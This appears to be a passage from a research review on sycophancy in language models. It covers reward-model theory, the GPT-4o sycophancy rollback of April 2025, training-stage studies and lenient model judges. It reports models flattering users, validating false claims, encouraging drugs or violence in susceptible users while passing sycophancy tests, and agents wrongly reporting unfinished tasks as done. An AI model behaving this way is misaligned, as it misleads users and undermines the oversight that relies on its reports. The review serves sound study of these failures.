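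Raters can prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons even when the mean reward gap doesn't favour agreement. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth recommends a dangerous dose and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons overall. But the mean reward gap, in log-odds, is 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.095, because the dangerous answer's very low reward outweighs the small advantage of the others.

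Very weak pressure would make this model slightly less agreeable, but at $\beta = 1$ the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 37%. By then, tuning has almost eliminated the dangerous answer, so its probability can't fall much further, while the milder endorsements keep becoming more likely. The mean reward gap therefore reliably predicts the direction of change only when pressure is weak. Under stronger pressure, the highest-scoring answers matter most. This could be one reason why Sharma and colleagues' results were so mixed.

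$B$ measures a bias towards whatever the user believes, so balancing the data between two sides of a debate doesn't remove that bias. If raters prefer replies that agree with the user, whether the user is conservative or liberal, the reward model learns to give higher scores to agreement in both cases.

### A penalty that restores the starting rate

Shapira and colleagues then work out the smallest correction that would stop tuning from increasing sycophancy. They look for the model closest to the tuned one, in KL divergence, that agrees with false claims no more often than the starting model did. That model is what ordinary RLHF produces when a fixed amount, $\alpha$, is subtracted from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim.

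Subtracting $\alpha$ multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by $e^{-\beta\alpha}$, so the rate of agreement after tuning becomes

$$\frac{p\, m_1 e^{-\beta\alpha}}{p\, m_1 e^{-\beta\alpha} + (1-p)\, m_0}$$

This equals the starting rate, $p$, when $m_1 e^{-\beta\alpha} = m_0$. Solving for the penalty gives

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, tuning already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. In the 60–40 example, $m_1/m_0$ is $1.5^\beta$, so the penalty is 0.405 at any pressure, which exactly cancels the reward gap. In the dangerous-dose example, the penalty is 0.30 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.38 at $\beta = 5$, so developers would need to adjust it as the pressure changes.

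The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so it doesn't change the ranking among agreeing answers or among corrections. The model can therefore keep what it has learned about clarity, tone and detail. But a model that endorsed the amoxicillin plan 30% of the time before tuning will still endorse it 30% of the time afterwards.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts. They haven't trained a model with either version, but they cite earlier experiments in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Detecting agreement with a false claim is the hard part. A detector has to distinguish false claims from true ones, because otherwise the penalty would also teach the model to contradict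 users who are right. It also has to identify beliefs that users only imply, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from a test set released by Sharma and colleagues. In one, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they told a model to write 64 answers that supported the user's view and 64 that were accurate and corrected any mistake. They then scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

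The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user objected to an answer than when the user suggested one. Corrections scored higher on the other 60–70%, so tuning should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

The 30–40% figure has several weaknesses. The instruction to support the user may have produced warmer or more assertive answers, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone, so some of the gap may reflect style. Some prompts contain no false belief. One of the three examples the researchers drew at random asks for the model's favourite colour, with the user guessing blue. The prompts also include 1,817 in which the user suggests the right answer, and a reward model should favour agreement on those.

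The second experiment tested whether the gap predicts how behaviour changes. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, which had gone through SFT but not RLHF. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

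This was partly bound to happen, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. If it gives agreement higher scores on a prompt, choosing the highest-scoring answer will tend to select agreement. The experiment does show that a gap measured on answers written on request carries over to another model's ordinary answers, which wasn't guaranteed. A version of this model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT version, but this compares only two models.

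### Limits of the theory

The equations describe a reward model with unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible trade-off. Real training doesn't get that far. Bai and colleagues' penalty weight of 0.001 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1,000, at which even the model that began at 1% would agree every time. The pressures of 1 and 5 in the example are therefore better understood as measures of how far training has moved a model than as settings an engineer would choose.

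The theory also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. A model that learns to give way on questions where it was unsure might start giving way where it was sure, too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks like this. When a user's objection named another answer, most of the models that had gone through SFT or later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

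That result is consistent with the mathematics, because $p$ is the rate at which the starting model agrees *after* seeing the user's claim. A model can answer a neutral question with certainty and become less certain as soon as someone objects. So a model's ability to answer correctly may give it much less protection than the 1% example suggests.

The theory also doesn't explain why the starting model agrees with false claims. In the example, raters and optimisation account for the rise from 30% to 76%, but the initial 30% has to come from pretraining or SFT.

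### Raters who grade replies to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might favour agreement. A rater may think a supportive reply is kinder, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the belief and choose the reply that seems correct to them.

The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, which the researchers call author-coupled labelling. This rater shares any misconception the user has, while an independent rater might not. The researchers therefore conjecture that author-coupled ratings produce more sycophantic reward models than independent ratings do.

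Nobody has yet tested this directly, though a fairly simple experiment could. People would write prompts containing their real beliefs, both they and strangers would rate the same pairs of replies, and researchers would fit a separate reward model to each set of ratings. Existing datasets can't substitute because they differ in their prompts and instructions as well as their raters. The conjecture would apply to HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers chose between replies to their own messages. It would apply even more to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in chat apps, which come from users with real questions and beliefs.

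In an earlier experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved normally with everyone else.

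The researchers had designed these users to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users would. Its more practical finding is that the manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests. This makes sense if a model behaves badly only with the users most likely to reward it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

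OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The first, a brief one titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. In it, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with more detail. It described a model that went beyond flattery to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

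The theory would predict this when two rewards that rank corrections and agreeing answers in opposite orders are combined. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward is 0.3 higher for corrections than for agreeing answers, and that the thumbs-up reward is 0.405 higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. The combined reward is then higher for agreeing answers once the thumbs-up reward has more than about 43% of the weight. Developers who raised that weight gradually might see little sign of a problem until they passed this threshold.

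OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and most of the results were good:

| Check before release | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was "slightly off"; no one flagged sycophancy |
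| Safety tests | Focused mostly on harm by malicious users |

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The user trial was particularly unlikely to catch it because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and the new reward had trained the model partly to obtain those ratings. A model that won approval by agreeing with people would have passed easily. OpenAI released the model because the trial results were favourable, despite the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials went well.

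The episode is the best evidence from a deployed product that rewarding users' approval can make a model more agreeable. It also complicates the case against preference tuning, since OpenAI says another reward signal had restrained sycophancy until then. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said each of the changes "may have played a part". Neither account reports how the model behaved with the thumbs-up reward removed and the other changes left in place, so they don't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

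## The case that agreeableness comes from other sources

If raters are mainly responsible for sycophancy, models should show much less of it before preference tuning than after. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, which is early evidence against this explanation. Companies rarely release the intermediate versions of their models, so outsiders usually can't check whether the same is true of other models.

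### Three model families, stage by stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models whose developers had released a version from each major stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). They gave every version SycEval's pushback test, the opinion questions of Perez and colleagues, and ELEPHANT's test of how far a model protects the user's self-image. On the pushback test, they counted only cases in which a model gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

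The table shows six of their nine comparisons, with scores in per cent. The "Final" column includes whatever the developers did after preference tuning. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, this was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method designed for problems with checkable answers. SmolLM3's developers merged the preference-tuned model with another version.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
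|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Self-image | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Self-image | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was about a quarter of a point. SFT raised the self-image scores by 27 to 35 points. If raters' choices were the main cause of sycophancy, the larger increase should have come from preference tuning.

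The evidence that SFT makes models more agreeable is mixed. All three models gave way to pushback less often after SFT than after pretraining. But SmolLM3's developers trained it on worked reasoning before SFT, and at that point it gave way only 24.5% of the time. SFT then more than doubled the rate, to 53.4%.

Comparisons with the pretrained models are rough. These models can't hold a conversation, so Yang and colleagues gave them plain question-and-answer text to continue, and only 15–48% of their replies on ELEPHANT were coherent and relevant. The comparison between SFT and preference tuning is more reliable because both versions received the same prompts and nearly always gave usable replies.

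The 92% figure understates how much preference tuning contributed to sycophancy on opinion questions. A model that ignored the user's views would still side with them about half the time, so the neutral score is 50%, not zero. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42.0 after preference tuning, so 83% of its final sycophancy was already present after SFT. Preference tuning added 7.2 of the 21.4 points that Tülu 3 gained after pretraining, or about a third.

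OLMo 3's opinion score rose by 13.9 points after SFT, with only 2.2 points coming from preference tuning and 11.7 from the reinforcement learning that followed. On political questions, reinforcement learning raised the share of answers siding with the user from 75% to 93%. Yang and colleagues couldn't look for the cause in the data because the developers released that stage's prompts and rewards but not the model's answers. Neither the example answers nor the preference comparisons produced this increase, which is evidence against blaming a single stage.

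The ELEPHANT averages combine four measures but leave out two others, taken on Reddit posts whose writers were at fault, where some changes were large. Preference tuning raised the rate of hedging by 18 points in OLMo 3 and nearly 16 points in Tülu 3. It also made OLMo 3 17 points *less* likely to accept the writer's framing. Preference tuning therefore changed how these models gave advice more than the averages suggest, though not always for the worse.

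### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues then looked for the training data responsible. They began by finding a pattern in each model's activations that goes with agreeing. In each of 450 opinion questions, a user describes themselves, states a view and offers the model two options, A and B. The researchers recorded the activations once with the letter that agreed with the user and once with the other letter, then averaged the differences:

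$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{450} \sum_{i=1}^{450} \left[ \mathbf{a}(p_i, \text{agree}) - \mathbf{a}(p_i, \text{disagree}) \right]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of activations at one layer of the network and $p_i$ is a question. Everything before the answer letter is the same in both cases and cancels out, leaving a direction $\mathbf{v}$ associated with agreement.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they added it to the models' activations on 20 new prompts. In one, a teacher asks the model to confirm that blood is blue inside the body. A model judge scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 23 to about 50 in SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but barely changed in OLMo 3.

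Next, they had each final model read samples of its own training data and measured how far the activations pointed in this direction:

$$s(x) = (\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x) - \boldsymbol{\mu}) \cdot \hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x)$ is the average activation over a training example $x$, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average over all sampled training data, and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the direction scaled to length one. A positive score means the example activates the direction more than typical training data does.

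| Model | Average score, SFT data | Average score, preference data | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 | +0.052 | +0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 | +0.014 | +0.001 | 7 |

The average example scored about the same in SFT and preference data for SmolLM3, slightly higher in preference data for OLMo 3, and higher in SFT data for Tülu 3. But the models saw far more SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

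They also caution that the scores can't establish a cause. A dataset can activate the direction strongly without making the model more agreeable, and only retraining without that dataset would show whether it mattered. The examples give a further reason for doubt. A typical item in OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset is a maths problem about a farmer called Mr Johnson, who weighs his cattle to check a news report. A typical item in Tülu 3's is about another Mr Johnson, who takes his children to the pool. The answers work through the arithmetic and contain no flattery. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a friendly, personal style.

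This direction may also partly track the word "Agree". When the researchers pushed the models hard along it, the models leaned towards answering "Agree" even to statements the user had rejected. The ranking of datasets was also unstable for Tülu 3, where the rankings from the pretrained and final models had a correlation of only 0.18, compared with 0.91 for OLMo 3.

Average scores are a poor guide to preference data in particular, because DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. If both answers in every pair were equally gushing, the average would be high, but the pairs wouldn't train the model to gush more. By Yang and colleagues' own measure, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, by 0.020 to 0.025, so the preference data favoured the agreement direction. Since the preference-tuned models weren't consistently more sycophantic,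 either this difference was too small to matter or the measure misses much of what makes a model sycophantic.

### What raters choose when the user is wrong

Sharma and colleagues' analysis of HH-RLHF didn't distinguish agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a grader to separate the two cases. A language model first labels each of the user's claims, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable, then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreement counts as inappropriate only when the reply should have challenged the claim but didn't. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority of three human annotators 92% of the time. In all 24 of its mistakes, it flagged a reply that the annotators had accepted.

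The researchers applied the grader to three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote between two models' answers), and Community Alignment (with annotators from five countries). Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | Gap for all agreement | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
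|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |

Much of the agreement that raters rewarded was therefore warranted. Preferred replies were also 0.7 to 4.1 points less likely to challenge a user who was right. Raters' apparent taste for flattery may partly be a reasonable dislike of mistaken corrections.

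The averages are small, but at least one bias within them is large. When Chatbot Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Such claims resemble the requests for personal advice on which Cheng, Lee and colleagues found models so affirming. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement when they rate replies to their own prompts. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, because its users vote on replies to their own prompts. But the HH-RLHF crowdworkers also rated replies to their own prompts, and their gap was much smaller.

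### Warmth without raters

A model can become more sycophantic without learning from any new preferences. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) showed this with supervised fine-tuning alone in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models on these replies, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, and tested them on questions about medicine, conspiracy theories and general knowledge.

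In an example from an Oxford Internet Institute summary (2026) of the study, most models asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack call the idea a hoax, while a warm model might describe coughing as an interesting response to a heart attack.

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on questions without added context. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and about 12 points when the user also expressed an emotion. The published version reports increases of 10 to 30 points.

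Fine-tuning in general is unlikely to explain the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues also rewrote the replies in a cold, direct style and trained two of the models on those. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models also did not become less capable overall, since four of the five did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, also increased errors, although less consistently. However, the rewriting may have softened some corrections, and the models could have learned to soften corrections directly from those examples.

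Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often tell white lies and soften hard truths to protect a relationship. If models learn from human text that warmth and tact go together with agreement, training them to be warm may also make them more agreeable. Part of the cause would then lie in pretraining. But developers had already tuned all five models, so warmth training may have strengthened a tendency that raters had helped to create.

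Raters could also make a model more agreeable without ever favouring a false statement. If they preferred warm replies, preference tuning would make the model warmer, which could lead it to agree with users more. A dataset audit that looked only for agreement with false claims would miss this.

### Rubrics and user profiles

Developers can also introduce sycophancy through the instructions they give to a model judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 appealing values, including empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. They didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that validate the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, they used rubrics that rewarded the opposite of each value.

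They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, with the judge's scores as the reward. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposing rubrics, a gap of 2.95 points. The models trained to show the values had the higher rate in all 20 pairs. The gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended.

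A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.9%, so emphasising the values added only about two points. The researchers had also picked values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. When they tried 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree, but it doesn't measure how often developers' rubrics do this.

Some agreeableness depends on the text a model receives just before it answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to elicit agreement with a doubtful claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation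 about maths, science and coding came between the user's own profile and the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no added text.

The invented users had unusually clear personalities, and the researchers tailored each message to its user, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. The result still agrees with Jain, Park and colleagues' finding that memory profiles built from real chats made several models more sycophantic. However, a profile can only bring out a tendency the model already has. Profiles help explain why the same model flatters one user more than another, but not how the model learned to flatter.

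### How raters could still be responsible

The two-point gaps in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit look negligible partly because both replies in a pair usually received the same label. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred reply agreed inappropriately in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 6.4%. So when just one reply agreed inappropriately, raters preferred it 58% of the time (8.8 / 15.2). This is close to the 60–40 preference in the earlier amoxicillin example, which optimisation turned into a strong tendency to agree.

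The table applies Shapira and colleagues' formula to all three datasets, for a model that starts by agreeing with 30% of false claims.

| Dataset | Inappropriate agreement chosen when replies differ | Agreement after tuning at $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 68% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 56% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 32% |

These figures are illustrative because they assume that inappropriate agreement alone explains raters' choices in these pairs. The preferred replies may also have been clearer or more complete. The labels are uncertain too, since the grading models agreed only moderately on which replies were inappropriate. Still, the calculation shows that a two-point gap isn't necessarily harmless.

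If raters' bias had grown this much in the models that Yang and colleagues tested, preference tuning should have raised the models' scores far more than it did. The models' developers may have applied too little optimisation pressure, or the preference data may have contained less bias. The GPT-4o update suggests that a different reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can have a larger effect. A small bias could therefore make commercial models much more agreeable, but it seems to have had little effect in these three model families.

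It also isn't clear how much human judgement went into the preference data for these families. The name of one of SmolLM3's two preference datasets includes both Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, a large and a small model from Alibaba, which suggests that each pair compares an answer from one with an answer from the other. If so, part of SmolLM3's preference tuning taught it to resemble the larger model, and its results are weak evidence of people's tastes.

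The SFT data raise a more serious objection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced models, which had already gone through preference tuning, wrote a sizable portion of it. Several of SmolLM3's SFT datasets also have Qwen3 32B in their names. If raters taught a large model to open every reply with praise, and a smaller model learned to imitate those replies, the smaller model would be sycophantic after SFT, before anyone had compared its own answers. Anyone using a stage-by-stage test would then attribute the praise to SFT.

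Yang and colleagues can't rule this out, because the companies behind the larger models don't publish their full training recipes. As a preliminary check, they scored a separate human preference dataset and found that it activated the agreement direction less than either the SFT data or the preference data did. But this was again an average over one dataset, so it can't be used to determine what the larger models had learned from their own raters.

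Imitation of SFT examples is unlikely to explain all of the agreeableness, because the three pretrained models sided with the user on about 72% of the opinion questions before seeing any. Some of this may not be sycophancy, since the models may have been predicting how the person described would answer. Recent web text also contains many chatbot replies, so a model could pick up some of their habits during pretraining.

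Model size is another reason for caution. The largest model that Yang and colleagues tested has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, so how much each training stage contributes to agreeableness may also change with size.

### An experiment to separate the stages

To measure how much each stage contributes, researchers would need to control who wrote the SFT answers and who compared the answers used for preference tuning. They could start with a model pretrained on text from before chatbots became common, then fine-tune it on answers that people wrote without a chatbot's help. This model would be the "untuned teacher". A copy of it, preference-tuned on human comparisons, would be the "tuned teacher".

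Both teachers would then answer the same prompts, and the researchers would train fresh copies of the pretrained model, the students, on one set of answers or the other. Any difference between the two groups of students would come from the raters' influence on the tuned teacher's answers. If both groups were about equally sycophantic, and much more so than the pretrained model, the increase at SFT could be explained without raters.

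The researchers would next divide each group of students into three. One third would get no further training. Another would be preference-tuned on people's real choices. The last would be tuned on the same pairs of answers, but with the labels changed wherever a rater had preferred agreement with a false claim to a correction. If sycophancy rose with the real choices but not with the changed labels, raters' preference for agreement would be the cause. If it rose equally with both, the cause would be something else in the pairs, such as warmth.

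The students would need a test that separates warranted from inappropriate agreement, because otherwise a model that had only learned to accept good corrections would look worse. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with several model sizes and different levels of optimisation pressure. Raters might have almost no effect on a small model under weak pressure, even if the same comparisons would make a large commercial model much more sycophantic.

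## How often model judges approve wrong answers

Models that grade answers can also be too agreeable, approving work that should fail. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the judges it tested tended to mark trivia answers "correct" when unsure. Newer studies have measured how often judges approve bad work on other tasks. The rates vary greatly, and a few judges tend to reject good work instead.

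### Feedback on faulty student programs

Jain and colleagues report some of the starkest figures, using 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students wrote for 69 assignments. In an example from the judges' instructions, a student has to swap the values of two variables and writes `x, y = x, y`, which changes nothing. Useful feedback would point the student to `x, y = y, x`.

Fourteen models wrote feedback on every program, then judged each comment, including their own, as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, marking a comment as invalid if it gave wrong advice or described code that wasn't in the program. They counted comments that were merely unnecessary as valid, so a judge didn't have to be especially strict to match the experts.

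Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception to the earlier pattern of a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%. It had the highest TNR (53.5%) but also the lowest TPR (83.8%), so it caught more bad comments partly by rejecting more good ones.

The judges also tended to miss the same mistakes. At least 26% of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, and the judges unanimously rejected only 2% of them. By contrast, they unanimously approved about 58% of the valid comments. A few of the misses may be clerical errors, because some judges returned verdicts that the researchers couldn't match to a comment.

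Only 453 of the 5,973 comments that the experts labelled were invalid, or about 7.6%, so overall accuracy hides the judges' leniency. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would label 90.6% of the comments correctly, while one that approved every comment would score 92.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates give an accuracy of only 81.5%, even though it caught more than twice as many invalid comments as most of the other judges.

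### How leniency shrinks differences

A lenient judge also makes systems look more alike than they are. If a share $g$ of a system's answers are good, the judge approves a share

$$a = \text{TPR} \cdot g + (1 - \text{TNR})(1 - g) = (1 - \text{TNR}) + (\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1)\, g$$

With a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, the judge approves 75% of the answers from a system that is always wrong. Each percentage point of accuracy adds only 0.21 points to the score. The two systems in the earlier example, which are right 90% and 50% of the time, therefore score 8.4 points apart instead of 40.

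The table compares this judge with three others. The accuracy column uses the mix of good and bad comments in the student feedback.

| Judge | Accuracy | Score for a system right 90% of the time | Score for a system right 50% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 92.4% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| TPR 96%, TNR 25% | 90.6% | 93.9% | 85.5% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates | 81.5% | 80.1% | 65.2% | 14.9 |
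| Perfect | 100% | 90% | 50% | 40 |

Among the three imperfect judges, the least accurate preserves the most of the difference.

Small differences are also harder to tell from chance. If one system is right 90% of the time and another 80%, the lenient judge would score them at 93.9% and 91.8%. A developer would need about 12 times as many answers to detect that gap as with a perfect judge.

The inflation mostly benefits weak systems. This judge adds 35.5 points to the score of a system that is right half the time and 3.9 points to that of one that is right 90% of the time. The score is correct for a system that is right about 95% of the time, because the judge wrongly rejects as many good answers as it wrongly approves bad ones.

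The calculation assumes that a judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every system, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If a weak system's mistakes are easier to spot, the judge's TNR will be higher for that system, and the scores will shrink less than the formula predicts.

Individual judges can also underestimate how many comments are valid. The experts found 92.8% of the comments from one model, Qwen Coder Plus, to be valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The largest error was an underestimate, even though the judges overestimated on average. A developer who switched judges between two tests could mistake the effect of the switch for a difference of more than 20 percentage points in quality.

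### Agents that say they have finished

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 recorded runs in which AI agents carried out tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. The agents had failed in 57% of the runs, and leniency is easier to see when failures are common. Each judge read the agent's written reasoning and actions, saw the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Three people independently labelled every run, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements.

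The researchers also picked out 284 hard runs, mostly ones the three people had disagreed on. The table gives results for five of the judges.

| Judge | TPR, all runs | TNR, all runs | TPR, hard runs | TNR, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |
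| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, and it approved failed runs about as often as it rejected successful ones. Most of the others were lenient, some extremely so. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were strict and rejected many successful runs.

These rates are much better than those for the student feedback, but newer models can't fully explain the difference. GPT-4o, a judge in both studies, rejected 69% of the failed runs, a higher TNR than any of the 14 judges achieved on the students' programs. Judges evidently catch some kinds of mistake much more easily than others.

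In two-thirds of all their errors, the judges accepted a task that the agent had left incomplete. Sun and colleagues report that this was the most common error for every judge and made up at least 48% of each judge's mistakes. The 48% minimum can't be right for the strict judges. Claude Haiku 4.5's rates imply that it wrongly accepted about 74 failed runs and wrongly rejected about 84 successful ones, so wrong acceptances of all kinds make up 47% of its errors. Accepting incomplete tasks could still be its most common error, since wrong rejections have several causes.

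On the hard runs, the average judge was right 52% of the time. A judge that rejected everything would have been right about 70% of the time, because the researchers chose more failures than successes. They also looked for failures whose records read like successes, so the hard runs overstate how often judges approve failures in ordinary use. But the hard runs are a fair test of how judges perform when an agent wrongly reports that it has finished, which is when a developer most needs a reliable judge.

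Some of the acceptances are debatable. A run counted as a failure if the agent gave a correct answer without obtaining or checking it on the computer. The judges' instructions included this rule, so accepting such a run was an error, but a less serious one than accepting one in which the agent never finished the task.

Reliable judges were also expensive. Judging all 1,019 runs cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. Judges that cost less than $3 were right about at most 57% of the hard runs. Training an agent by reinforcement learning can require millions of verdicts, so developers have a strong incentive to use cheaper judges. Many of these are lenient, and the agent is rewarded for every failed run they approve.

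### Marking with an answer key

Rejecting a wrong answer should be easier for a judge that has the correct one. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave this easier task to 16 small models, each with at most 14 billion parameters. Each judge received a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and had to classify the solution as correct or incorrect. The questions covered mathematics, science and general reasoning, and a computer program supplied the official verdicts.

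The three best judges, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, were each right about 89% of the time when they answered in a single word. Of their errors, 60–65% were wrong answers that they accepted. That share understates their tendency to accept answers, because around 70% of the solutions were correct, which gave the judges more than twice as many chances to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one. The figures imply that Phi-4 accepted a little over a fifth of the wrong answers and rejected about 5–6% of the right ones.

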